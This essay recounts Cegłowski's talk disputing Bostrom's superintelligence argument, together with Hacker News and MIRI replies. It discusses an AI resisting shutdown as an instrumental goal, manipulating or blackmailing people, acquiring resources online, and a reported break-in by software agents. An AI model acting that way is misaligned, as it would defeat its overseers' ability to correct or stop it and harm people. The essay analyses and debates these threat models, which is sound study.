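# Hacker News on Maciej Cegłowski's "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People"

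## The talk, the book it attacked and the forum that discussed it

"Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" is a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia. In it, he disputes the argument that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly escape human control and destroy humanity, which is best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Cegłowski posted the text on his blog, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Programmers then argued about it on Hacker News, a forum for sharing and discussing links run by the startup investor Y Combinator. One thread reached 580 comments that December, and users discussed the text again in 2018 and in June 2026.

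### The speaker and the book

Cegłowski came to AI as a critic of the web industry. On his blog's author page, *This Guy Right Here*, he describes himself as an "ex-painter and computer guy", a native of Warsaw who moved to the United States at six. His CV also lists a degree in Russian and studio art, a job at Yahoo's internal startup incubator, and work on several search and recommendation engines, so he knew some of the older machine learning techniques first-hand. Since 2009 he has run Pinboard, a paid site for saving and tagging links, by himself. In July 2016 Pinboard (2016) reported 24,000 active users, revenue of $234,000, running costs of about $17,000 a year, and no outside funding in any year.

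Cegłowski's business, Pinboard, does not need venture capital, and from 2013 he gave conference talks criticizing companies that do, chiefly for their dependence on advertising and the surveillance that comes with it. Earlier in 2016 he had entered Pinboard in a Hacker News contest for a place in a Y Combinator fellowship. Pinboard got the most votes, but Y Combinator did not choose it.

According to his CV, he is now looking for work on the "social and civilizational consequences of AI" with organisations that regard the technology as transformative. The CV lists the Zagreb talk, misdated to 2015, as a critique of "hard takeoff" scenarios, in which a machine goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. That description is too narrow, since much of the 2016 text is about the people who believe in such scenarios and how the belief affects them.

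Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, though Cegłowski told his audience it came out "last year". Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses "superintelligence" to mean a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. He argues that once machines reach about the human level, superintelligence could be close, because a machine that is good at designing AI can redesign itself or build its successor, and each version is then better at making the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

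The other half of his argument is about goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be benevolent. Machines with very different final goals would also have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. A superintelligence designed with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction and to take what people need, and it might well succeed. Much of the book is about how to control such a machine or give it goals that people could live with. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction loosely adapted from the book, has a similar structure. It covers why superintelligence is a concern, what a hard takeoff would change, and what could make the outcome safe.

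Cegłowski says in the talk that Bostrom presents the intelligence explosion as "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". Bostrom is more guarded, writing in his preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

### Six premises and a robot that tells jokes

The talk opens with a runaway reaction that serious people did worry about. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the heat of the bomb might ignite the atmosphere by fusing its nitrogen:

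N-14 + N-14 → Mg-24 + α + 17.7 MeV

Two nitrogen nuclei would form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, releasing a good deal of energy. The physicists calculated that this energy would not keep the reaction going. Cegłowski adds that they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He presents machine intelligence as a second case of a feared runaway reaction, and accepts that enough people take it seriously for it to deserve a reply. Near the end, he compares people absorbed in superintelligence to bomb scientists so preoccupied with the atmosphere that they forget they are making nuclear weapons. The weapons in this comparison are surveillance and the power that machine learning gives some people over others.

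He then sets out six premises that Bostrom's argument needs. The first is that thinking minds exist, which proves they are possible. The second is that the brain is ordinary matter, though extremely complicated, so with enough knowledge we could copy its structure and behaviour in electronics. Cegłowski thinks most people will accept this easily, but he notes that some religious believers would dispute it, as would the physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects that quantum effects play a part in the mind.

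The third premise is that many kinds of mind are possible and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He compares this to speed. Before the industrial age, someone who had seen a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could produce one only by first producing human beings. There might likewise be minds much cleverer than ours that engineers could build but evolution could not produce. He says that whether the limit is twice human intelligence or sixty thousand times is an "empirical question that we don't know how to answer".

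The fourth premise is that computers can still become smaller and faster. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might stall for economic or political reasons, but the premise requires only that several more orders of magnitude of improvement be physically possible. The fifth premise is that an artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics, taking microseconds where brains take hours. According to Cegłowski, anyone who accepts this must also believe that the machine could redesign itself, move into the new design and carry on, without having to relearn everything at the pace of a human education.

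The last premise, recursive self-improvement, is that an AI will want to become a better AI, however alien its goals. Cegłowski calls this the most "unabashedly American" of the six and illustrates it with the motivational speaker Tony Robbins.

The list is a fair account of how a machine might become very capable very fast. The first four premises concern what is possible, and Cegłowski has little quarrel with them as he presents them, so the argument depends mostly on the other two, machine speed and the urge to self-improve. He describes that urge in two ways, saying that the AI will "want to be a better AI" and that it will find improvement useful. Only the second is Bostrom's claim, and it is easier to defend, because more intelligence could help even a machine with no ambition do whatever it was doing. None of the six premises is about harm, so a mind could satisfy them all and still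 be kind. The story that follows the list adds the missing step, that the machine's goals would by default take no account of human welfare.

In this story a team is building a robot to say funny things. Every day the engineers redesign the software, compile it and listen to a joke. The early jokes are feeble (what is grey and can't swim? a castle), but later ones are passable. As the robot improves, it begins to help redesign itself, and soon it is funnier than anyone around it. Then the researchers go home for the weekend, and the robot spends two days recompiling itself, improving the part of itself that is good at optimising. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. It greets the researchers with a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who communicates with it, until humans are extinct. A few people manage to beg it to stop, and it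 explains, in a message so funny that it kills them, that its goal is to be funny and it does not care whether people live or die. Afterwards it builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse.

Cegłowski says this "caricature" is "not trying to convince you of it, but vaccinate you against it". The robot is a version of the argument that will persuade nobody, yet it leaves out very little. The weekend is the fast takeoff, the recompiling is recursive self-improvement, and the indifference to human life is the orthogonality thesis. Even the silliness is in the original, because the standard example among people who worry about AI risk is a machine that fills the universe with paper clips, chosen because the goal is so trivial. The robot can therefore make a listener laugh at the argument without showing that any step in it fails.

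He then turns to the believers' proposed remedy, which is to design a "moral fixed point", a set of values that stays stable while the machine rewrites itself thousands of times. His example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Roughly, the machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. "Now go write the code", Cegłowski tells the developers in the room. He likens the AI of these scenarios to a genie that grants wishes too literally. He compares the plan to write down human values exactly to the early twentieth-century attempt to put all of mathematics on a strict logical foundation, which he says ended in disaster.

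### The inside view and the outside view

Before offering his own objections, Cegłowski describes how easily he is persuaded. In his twenties he used to drive home through the Vermont forest listening to Art Bell, a late-night radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to take him. Scenarios of AI takeover give him the same feeling. He takes his name for the right response, "epistemic learned helplessness", from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander had read one crank history after another and believed each in turn, then believed the rebuttals. Because the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he should not trust his own sense of being convinced.

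Cegłowski distinguishes two ways to judge a claim. In his example, people in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". The householder first takes the *inside view*, which means judging the claim by its arguments. He asks how the visitors know about the UFO and why it is coming, and after an hour he is entirely persuaded. He can also take the *outside view* and judge the claim by its form and context, meaning who believes it and how they behave. The visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He concludes from all his experience that they belong to a cult, and he sends them away although he cannot fault their case.

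Forecasters use the phrase "outside view" to mean setting aside the details of a case and counting how often similar cases have turned out a certain way. Cegłowski's version relies on the listener's experience of what cults look like rather than on a count.

The two halves of the talk follow this distinction. On the inside view, Cegłowski finds the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions", and he raises eleven objections to them. On the outside view, he objects to AI alarm as a culture, mainly because he thinks it works like a religion. He means the second half for listeners who were not convinced by the first. He thinks even someone who finds the arguments persuasive should hesitate after seeing what believing them does to people.

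### Hacker News and its record of the talk

Anyone with an account can submit a link to Hacker News, and other users vote it up and comment on it. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of its age, so even popular stories sink, and comments within a thread are ranked the same way. Users with enough karma, which is roughly upvotes received minus downvotes, can downvote comments but not stories. Moderators and software that demotes overheated discussions also affect rank. Users can flag stories they think do not belong on the site. Around the time of the talk, the moderator who posts as dang explained that flags lower a story's rank, and that enough of them close it to new comments and hide it from most readers.

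Comment scores on Hacker News are not public. Paul Graham, who founded the site and posts as pg, hid them in 2011 to stop people from trying to score points off one another. He then asked users to vote on the matter in pg's *Poll* (2011), where the option to display scores drew 2,376 points and the option to hide them 1,772, but the scores stayed hidden. A month later, a commenter under HNPoints' *Want Hacker News Comment Scores Back?* (2011) pointed out that users could still see the scores of their own comments and that bad comments still turned grey. The lack of public scores makes it hard to judge what the forum thought of Cegłowski's talk. Outsiders can't tell how many supporters each comment had, and a comment's position on the page reflects its age and the moderators' decisions as well as votes.

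Cegłowski's favourite example of a technologist who behaves like the scheming machine he imagines is Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, the forum's owner, and later led OpenAI. He accuses Altman of secret political work "to swing the election". A year before the talk, Altman had made Hacker News an autonomous unit within Y Combinator (*Two HN Announcements*, 2015). The forum's FAQ describes its staff as editorially independent and promises that they moderate less when Y Combinator is the topic. This is the forum's own account, but a serious effort to bury the talk seems unlikely, since the thread drew 580 comments.

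Most of the attention came almost two months after Zagreb. The community weblog MetaFilter linked to the text on 22 December 2016. Boing Boing followed on the 23rd with a long extract and warm praise for Cegłowski's "expert puncturing" of AI alarm, and on the 31st the reading-list site Longform picked it out, as Longform's *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). On Hacker News the first submission that December drew four comments and the second 580. When a user submitted the talk yet again on 1 June 2026, dang listed the earlier threads in a comment under thoughtpeddler's *Superintelligence* (2026):

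| Submitted | Item number | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 13120213 | 4 |
| December 2016 | 13240811 | 580 |
| November 2018 | 18499973 | 248 |
| January 2023 | 34257025 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 48360137 | still open when dang made the list |

The gaps partly reflect Hacker News's rules. Moderators bury a repost as a duplicate if the story has had significant attention in the past year or so, and a thread with four comments evidently didn't count. thoughtpeddler suspected that news drove the timing. Google had published BERT, an influential language model, shortly before the 2018 thread, and January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, "needs no explanation". This may explain why people submitted the link, but it doesn't explain the response as well, since the submission made at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT drew only one comment.

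## Cegłowski's objections to the argument itself, and the replies

Cegłowski makes eleven inside-view objections in the text on Idle Words. He gives them comic titles and does not say which step of Bostrom's argument each one applies to. Three are about whether a very intelligent machine could get its way, two about what it would want, three about whether it could improve itself, and two about how fast it could learn and how much it could do alone. The eleventh is that people are too bad at building software to make such a machine safe, which seems to be a reason to worry about it.

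MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which Matthew Gray wrote in January 2017, is the fullest answer and takes the objections in order. On Hacker News in June 2026, the user holmesworcester reduced the talk to a numbered list. Seven of its eight entries restate inside-view objections, each ending in "so we're safe", with a counterargument in brackets. That wording sets too high a standard for each objection. Bostrom's conclusion needs every step to hold, so Cegłowski can make it less likely by casting doubt on several steps, without proving that anybody is safe. But modest doubts would still leave a good deal of risk when the possible harm is human extinction.

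### Cats, emus and the step from intelligence to power

The six premises lead to a machine far more intelligent than any person, but none of them is about whether such a machine could get what it wants from unwilling people. Cegłowski adds this step in the summary after his list, where the machine studies our emotions and talks us into giving it access to factories, custom DNA or the internet.

His first example against it is Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a cat carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can model this one's behaviour, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, his intelligence is no help. Cegłowski defends the choice of a disabled man by saying that an AI would begin on a server, without a body, and would have to talk to people to get anything done. He then gives the same task to Einstein, described as burly and muscular. Einstein could use force, but force has nothing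 to do with intelligence, and the cat might resist successfully.

The missing body is the weaker part of this objection. MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, hire freelancers, rent computers and copy one's own source code. An AI that needed to move a cat could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on a break-in by OpenAI's software agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, so a program doesn't need a body to do damage.

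Cegłowski's point about understanding is stronger. He says that with a big enough gap in intelligence, a machine might be no more able to think like a human than we are to think like a cat. MIRI replies that people cooperate and act on abstract ideas, so someone with only a text channel can persuade, hire or blackmail them, which nobody can do to a cat. A machine can also learn about people from the large amount they have written, while cats leave no writing. The Hacker News user dan-robertson remarked in 2026 that language models are already generally good at understanding what people mean. Those models are not vastly more intelligent than people, so they don't show what would happen across a much wider gap, but the trend so far is evidence against Cegłowski's point.

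The liveliest argument in the June 2026 Hacker News thread was about Cegłowski's example of Einstein and the cat. emtel called it "hilariously bad", because owners get unwilling cats into carriers all the time, mostly by being cleverer than the cat. Even a tiger will end up in a carrier if someone drugs its food, and no tiger can conceive of a tranquilliser. suzzer99 added that zookeepers can do it without drugs, by feeding the tiger in the carrier for months and then one day shutting the door. ethin objected that emtel's methods were all brute force. emtel asked what would not count as brute force, and fragmede suggested learning to speak cat and reasoning with the animal until it walked in. famouswaffles answered that cats have no language but humans do, and that some people have moved millions to act with only speeches and print. jjulius thought this missed the point.

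ethin and fragmede have Cegłowski's text on their side, because he does say that Hawking couldn't *talk* the cat into the carrier. But the claim is then too narrow to reassure anyone. People who fear a superintelligence are afraid of ending up in the carrier, and it would be no comfort to them that the machine had used drugs instead of conversation. emtel passes over something too. The tiger's keeper did not invent tranquillisers or build the cage, and without the civilisation that supplied them the keeper's intelligence would be worth much less.

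The third example is the Emu War of the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks tried to kill off the emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and, in Cegłowski's telling, won. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. They could wipe out a mosquito species by releasing males with a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit the gene, until too few females remain. holmesworcester thinks Australia could have killed every emu if it had mattered enough, and adds that people also wipe out species by accident, when they want something the species depends on. Accidental extinction is closer to Bostrom's fear than a war is, since the paper clip machine would harm people without being hostile to them.

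Cegłowski's emu example is better evidence about how quickly a machine could conquer people. The Australian army was cleverer and better armed than the emus and still failed, so a clever machine might also need several attempts, and people could respond between them. The example counts against a conquest completed in a weekend, but not against one that takes years.

Another commenter, socalgal2, dismissed all three examples as irrelevant because they concern control, not whether superintelligence will arrive. But Cegłowski set out to dispute that superintelligence is a risk to humanity, and it would be much less of a risk if it couldn't get its way.

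### Paper clips, poems and the idle roommate

Cegłowski takes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to mean that even very complex beings can have simple motivations, so a machine could have a rewarding conversation with you about Shakespeare and still turn you into paper clips. He says "I don't buy this argument at all", because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He expects the paper clip machine to spend its time writing poems about paper clips or arguing about them on Reddit.

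The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom needs only that such a mind could exist and that people might build one by mistake, so Cegłowski could be right about most minds without refuting the thesis. Only Cegłowski's suggestion that complex motivation is part of intelligence itself would contradict it, and his evidence is a cartoon robot in *Rick and Morty* that despairs on learning that its purpose is to pass the butter.

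MIRI asks the reader to picture a machine that compares two plans, writing poetry and building a factory, by the number of paper clips it expects from each. If

E[clips | factory] > E[clips | poetry],

it builds the factory, and an eloquent case for poetry makes no difference unless it changes those numbers. MIRI also compares the machine to a corporation that maximises its net present value, a simple aim that leads to a lot of complicated planning. The comparison is loose, because a real corporation consists of people with many motives of their own. The paper clip example is sound as far as it goes, and it shows that a simple goal and complicated reasoning can coexist. But the machine in it ranks plans by one fixed number from the start, and the example can't show whether training a real system would produce anything like that.

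Complex motivations wouldn't make a machine safe in any case. As MIRI explains, a machine with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on. Staying on therefore becomes an instrumental goal, and the machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if nobody programmed it to value survival. A machine whose goals were to write poems, win arguments and discuss Shakespeare would need electricity and computers for all three. Jach, the user who submitted Gray's reply to Hacker News, wrote in the June 2026 thread that the paper clip story exists mainly to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, and secondarily to show how different goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

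Cegłowski's other objection about goals is that an AI might lack ambition. His old roommate was the smartest person he ever met, but did nothing but lie around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Cegłowski says an AI might likewise use its enormous powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies. holmesworcester replies that other clever people overthrow the Czar or land rockets.

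MIRI grants that humans are not maximisers and takes this as a hopeful sign, because it suggests engineers might be able to build AI with limited ambitions. But MIRI doesn't expect them to get such a system without trying. The standard mathematics of economics, game theory and AI describes agents that maximise something, and "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Companies also have obvious reasons to prefer systems that solve more problems faster over one that plays World of Warcraft all day.

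The commercial half of that reply is more convincing. The roommate could stay idle because nobody was paying to redesign him, whereas a company whose model ignored its work would retrain it until it did the work. But a model can do assigned work well without wanting to conquer the galaxy, and MIRI's reply only partly explains why one would lead to the other. The roommate example is a fair answer to the claim that *every* intelligent agent will want to improve itself, but it does little to address the worry that some will and that developers will prefer them.

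### Whether a machine could improve itself

Cegłowski objects that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of people, command of language or the ability to make correct predictions. He says that without a definition, we don't even know that intelligence is a quantity that can be maximised. He adds that the human level might be a trade-off, and that anything much cleverer might despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

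MIRI answers a slightly different charge, that the case for worrying uses a vague word in two senses and depends on the switch for its conclusion. MIRI knows of no place where Bostrom does this. More usefully, it replies that the argument works without the word. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines evolved for different problems, so some problem-solving abilities must be very general. Such abilities would also help with planning, inventing and winning conflicts. This doesn't rule out a trade-off somewhere above the human level, but socalgal2 pointed out that a machine of merely human intelligence might be enough if it could copy itself, with everything it knew, and pass on its thoughts perfectly.

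A hard takeoff needs some feature of the machine that it can optimise again and again. In the argument from "actual AI", Cegłowski questions whether there is one. He says AI was succeeding in 2016 mainly because developers trained relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that radical advances in algorithms had little to do with it. The trained networks were opaque, so developers could find nowhere to tweak them to make them better, "short of retraining on even more data". Similarly, he can't become the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery. Brains are too interconnected for that, and he thinks artificial minds may be too.

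MIRI partly concedes the point about data, saying that it affects when superintelligence might arrive but not whether to start preparing. It rejects the brain surgery objection entirely. A program that found a faster way to do its own arithmetic could patch itself, restart and immediately work better, or it could copy its source code and build a "child". It could also acquire more hardware or improve its learning algorithm. None of this requires it to find the clever part of a trained network. Retraining, which Cegłowski himself allows as an exception, is also one way an AI could build a better successor. holmesworcester points out that AI can now write training data, though pixl97 warns that over time such data could drift away from what people need.

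So the two objections fail if they mean that self-improvement is impossible. They do better as objections to its speed. Suppose that the first redesign takes a year, that each new version works twice as fast as the last, and that nothing else slows the process down. The redesigns then take

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

in total, however many of them there are, and that is an explosion. Now suppose that each redesign also needs a six-month training run that no amount of cleverness can shorten. The machine then doubles its speed at most twice a year, which is very fast but gives people time to notice. Some of the Hacker News commenters made this point in practical terms. tim333 thought the main obstacle to a hard takeoff was hardware, because a model told to train and test a hundred improved versions of itself would use up computing power that human researchers could have spent better.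 liuliu argued that a self-improving system must at some point deal with the real world and wait for it.

By 2026 AI was helping to build AI, with less dramatic results than either side might have guessed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true. If the remaining problems are getting harder, AI could be doing a large share of the work without progress speeding up. Nothing at DeepMind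 has resembled the joke robot's weekend, but Cegłowski was wrong to think that there was nothing to tweak.

### Childhood and the desert island

Bostrom's argument also needs an artificial mind to develop at the speed of electronics, which Cegłowski challenges with his argument from childhood. Even the cleverest people start out helpless and need years of contact with the world and with other people. An AI might develop faster, but events in the real world take seconds or longer however fast the observer thinks, and the first AI would have only humans to interact with. He adds that more intelligent animal species have longer childhoods, so we might have to care for an AI for decades. holmesworcester replies by quoting the premise about computer speed back at Cegłowski. But this assumes the point in dispute, since Cegłowski listed the premise as one Bostrom needs, not one he believes.

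MIRI's main counterexample is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. MIRI says that AlphaGo had probably played about as many training games as Lee, but was about two years old while Lee was 33. The published figures don't support the claim about the number of games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that had beaten the European champion a few months before the Lee match. Its developers first trained it on about 160,000 games between strong human players. They then trained one part of the system on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself. If Lee had played ten games a day since the age of five, he would have played about 100,000.

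AlphaGo therefore needed hundreds of times more practice than a person, and is not an example of a machine that learns as much as a human from the same experience. It did fit that practice into a short time, which is the advantage MIRI wanted to illustrate. But this was possible only because the rules of Go define the game completely, so a computer can simulate it exactly and play both sides as fast as the hardware allows. Nobody can simulate a friendship or a hospital ward that exactly, so the AlphaGo example doesn't refute the argument from childhood for things that a machine must learn from the world itself.

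MIRI's example of a medical system fits the objection better. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years will have seen 100,000. MIRI estimates that about as many people deal with Britain's National Health Service every 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's data would gain the equivalent of fifty thousand years of experience by observing many patients at once, without speeding anything up. But a year of data can't show how a treatment turns out after ten years, however many patients it covers. In the June 2026 thread, blamestross, a distributed systems engineer, said that developers had got round the shortage of experience by starting with all the prose that humans ever wrote, and expected contact with reality to be the bottleneck from then on. Another commenter, socalgal2, noted that a machine can be duplicated with its knowledge intact,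 so only the first one has to go through the initial learning.

The argument from Gilligan's Island is named after an American television comedy about castaways. One of them, the Professor, is brilliant and makes a radio out of coconuts, but the group can't build a boat. Similarly, Cegłowski says, Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. He thinks intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation, and that people who worry about AI mistake it for a property of single minds.

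MIRI thinks this is backwards. It pictures a server farm with an Einstein on every circuit board. These Einsteins would need no hiring or training, would share each new insight with all the others, and would start with everything humanity has written down. On Hacker News, ACCount37 made a similar case against human institutions, which lose much of their members' effort to management and conflicting interests. garaetjjte asked for proof that a crowd of AIs would not have the same trouble.

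A crowd of Einsteins would be a good answer if the castaways lacked colleagues, but the chip designers lack mines, chemical plants and precision machinery, and more designers wouldn't help them much. holmesworcester's reply, that evolution dropped human brains into a savannah and they eventually launched rockets, has the same weakness, because getting to rockets took a very long time. Still, a real AI, unlike the castaways, would be connected to the economy that built it and could pay for what it needed, as MIRI said about the cat. This makes the machine more dangerous than the Professor, but it also gives it a reason to keep people alive and working until it could run the mines and factories without them.

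### The argument from insecure webcams

Cegłowski calls his remaining objection "Slavic pessimism". He says we can't even build a secure webcam, so he doubts we could write a correct and permanent set of values for a machine that will rewrite itself thousands of times. The people who propose this also say that we only get one chance. He mentions that someone had recently used a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars from Ethereum, a system for turning contracts into software. He adds that even code that experts have checked and people have used for years can contain crippling errors.

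All of this may be true, and it is a strong objection to the "moral fixed point", the remedy he describes earlier in the talk. But it doesn't show that a remedy is unnecessary. If anyone does build a superintelligence, a poor record with webcams makes a disaster more likely. holmesworcester's list of the talk's reasons for thinking we are safe doesn't include this argument.

MIRI accepts the pessimism and concludes that nobody should try to "solve ethics" or plan on getting everything right at the first attempt. It says researchers should look for designs that tolerate mistakes, such as systems that do limited tasks, have little effect on anything outside the task, or are "corrigible", meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. This is a more modest programme than the one Cegłowski mocks. His objection still partly applies, because people would also have to build the off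 switch for a superintelligence, and it could have a flaw that nobody finds in time.

The talk opens with the Los Alamos physicists, who had calculated a margin of safety before they tested the bomb. The Hacker News user smaudet pointed out in June 2026 that nobody has calculated such a margin for AI, and if Cegłowski is right about how badly we build things, that is a reason for more concern.

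## Judging the idea by the people who believe it

Cegłowski's argument from the outside view is roughly that clever people can talk others, and themselves, into believing false things, and that belief in AI risk looks like a religion and has bad effects on the people who hold it. He concludes that a listener should distrust the belief, even without being able to say where the reasoning goes wrong.

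### The skill of believing arguments

The first step comes from Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). The essay opens with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, which means accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if they dislike it. Alexander came to think that this skill would be dangerous for most people. After his experience with the crank histories, he prefers to trust the professors on subjects he doesn't know well. He adds that this is sound reasoning about probability, because if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true.

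Cegłowski applies this to people who believe in superintelligence, many of whom he calls "freakishly smart". He asks whether their arguments are right, or whether very clever people are prone to this kind of conversion and good at spreading it.

But Alexander's rule doesn't clearly favour Cegłowski. Alexander defers to experts, and not all AI experts dismissed the danger. MIRI lists ten well-known researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, as evidence that the idea looks respectable even from outside. Alexander took the danger seriously enough to write the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Cegłowski could reply that Alexander is one more clever person who fell for the idea, but then it is hard to say whose judgement a cautious listener should rely on.

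### A god that programmers build

Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence a religion with a "clever hack" for atheists, who don't have to believe in God at the outset because they can imagine building one. They imagine the machine as all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how well they write the code. Believers must act at once, and they need money. He also lists four ways the machine could offer immortality. It might keep the body young, copy the brain into a computer, reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories, or, if our world is already a simulation, restore them from a backup.

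MIRI answers that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that only the arguments and results show which one can. The resemblance to religion still matters, because it gives people a motive other than the evidence to believe in superintelligence. Their enthusiasm is therefore less informative, but the resemblance has no bearing on what a machine could do.

The charge of grandiosity is about very large numbers. Bostrom imagines the happiness of each future life as a single teardrop of joy, and says the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. With so much at stake, even a minute chance of helping seems to outweigh everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a one in a trillion chance of saving 10³⁰ future people. The expected number of lives saved is

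10⁻¹² × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁸,

or a billion billion, so no project that helps only the people now alive could compete. Cegłowski calls this a "parlor trick" and compares it to communism, under which people had to go without basic comforts until someone had fixed the world. His criticism is fair when the case for working on AI depends on such a sum. But there are also about eight billion people alive today, and if the chance of disaster is not tiny, nobody needs the teardrops.

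Cegłowski thinks the most harmful effect of the belief is "AI cosplay", in which believers behave like the machine they fear. Bostrom's book names six skills that a machine would need for a takeover: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Cegłowski says believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through the same list. His main example is Altman, who had assigned teams to reinvent cities. Altman clearly shared the belief, since his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He helped to found OpenAI later that year. Cegłowski doesn't mention OpenAI, although it would have suited his related charge of megalomania, that people who expect a machine to take over the world use this as a reason to take it over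 first.

MIRI doubts that people who worry about AI are more manipulative than other programmers, and one famous investor isn't enough evidence to settle the question. It adds that nobody would base the nuclear security budget on the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

In the June 2026 Hacker News thread, socalgal2 went through these charges one by one, stopping before the one about cosplay. The commenter agreed that some believers seem religious and that many think they should be in charge, but replied each time that this was no argument against superintelligence. That objection is correct if Cegłowski is trying to show that superintelligence won't happen. But he introduces this half of the talk by asking what kind of person the belief turns you into, and a belief can do harm whether or not it is true. He goes wrong when he uses the harm as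 a reason not to take the belief seriously, because if the danger is real, people need to know about it even if some of them react badly.

### Clowns, cranks and Norman Borlaug

A commenter on LessWrong, the main site of the rationalist community, accused Cegłowski of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is wrong. The commenter was objecting to the talk's remark that a computer taking over the world is a staple of science fiction. The commenter added that the Los Alamos physicists had calculated whether the atmosphere would catch fire instead of just ridiculing the fear, since everyone's survival depended on the answer.

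This criticism is unfair to the talk as a whole, because Cegłowski gives eleven reasons for thinking Bostrom is wrong before he turns to psychology. It better fits the part where he addresses people who aren't convinced by those reasons. The Los Alamos comparison also weakens his case more than it would weaken most critics', because he chose it himself.

MIRI accepts that it is reasonable to be more suspicious of someone who looks like a crank, but says that looks should count for little once you have heard the person's argument. A clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to ridicule as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, so you can't use ridicule to find out which of them is right. You can find out by subtracting 2 from both sides twice, which turns the first claim into 0 = 0 and the second into 0 = 1.

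MIRI's main example is Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yielding wheat is often credited with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, anyone taking the outside view would have rejected the prediction, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully have made it. MIRI thinks a rule that misses every "first" is acceptable if experiments are cheap, but disastrous otherwise.

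Borlaug is an awkward choice, though, because his experiments were fairly cheap. He could plant the wheat and let doubters count the grain, so nobody had to rely on his arguments or his manner. MIRI's advice to judge the argument also assumes that the listener can do so, and Alexander and Cegłowski say they can't.

### Starting at one in a thousand

The person who posted the talk on LessWrong defended it as a more modest argument than a refutation of Bostrom. On this reading, Cegłowski is saying that such a strange idea, with such followers, should start with a very low probability, and that people should demand a lot of evidence before they rearrange their lives around it. The commenter who had complained of Bulverism was willing to start with a low probability, but replied that what matters is how much the evidence then changes it.

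The numbers in the following example are an illustration and not an estimate of the risk from AI. A listener begins by giving a strange claim a probability of 1 in 1,000. A gifted speaker then argues for it. The speaker would persuade this listener 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. If the listener is persuaded, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.6) ≈ 0.0015,

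or about 0.15%. Now suppose that, instead of hearing the speaker, the listener sees the result of a check that the claim would pass 50% of the time if true and only 1% of the time if false. If it passes, the probability becomes

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048,

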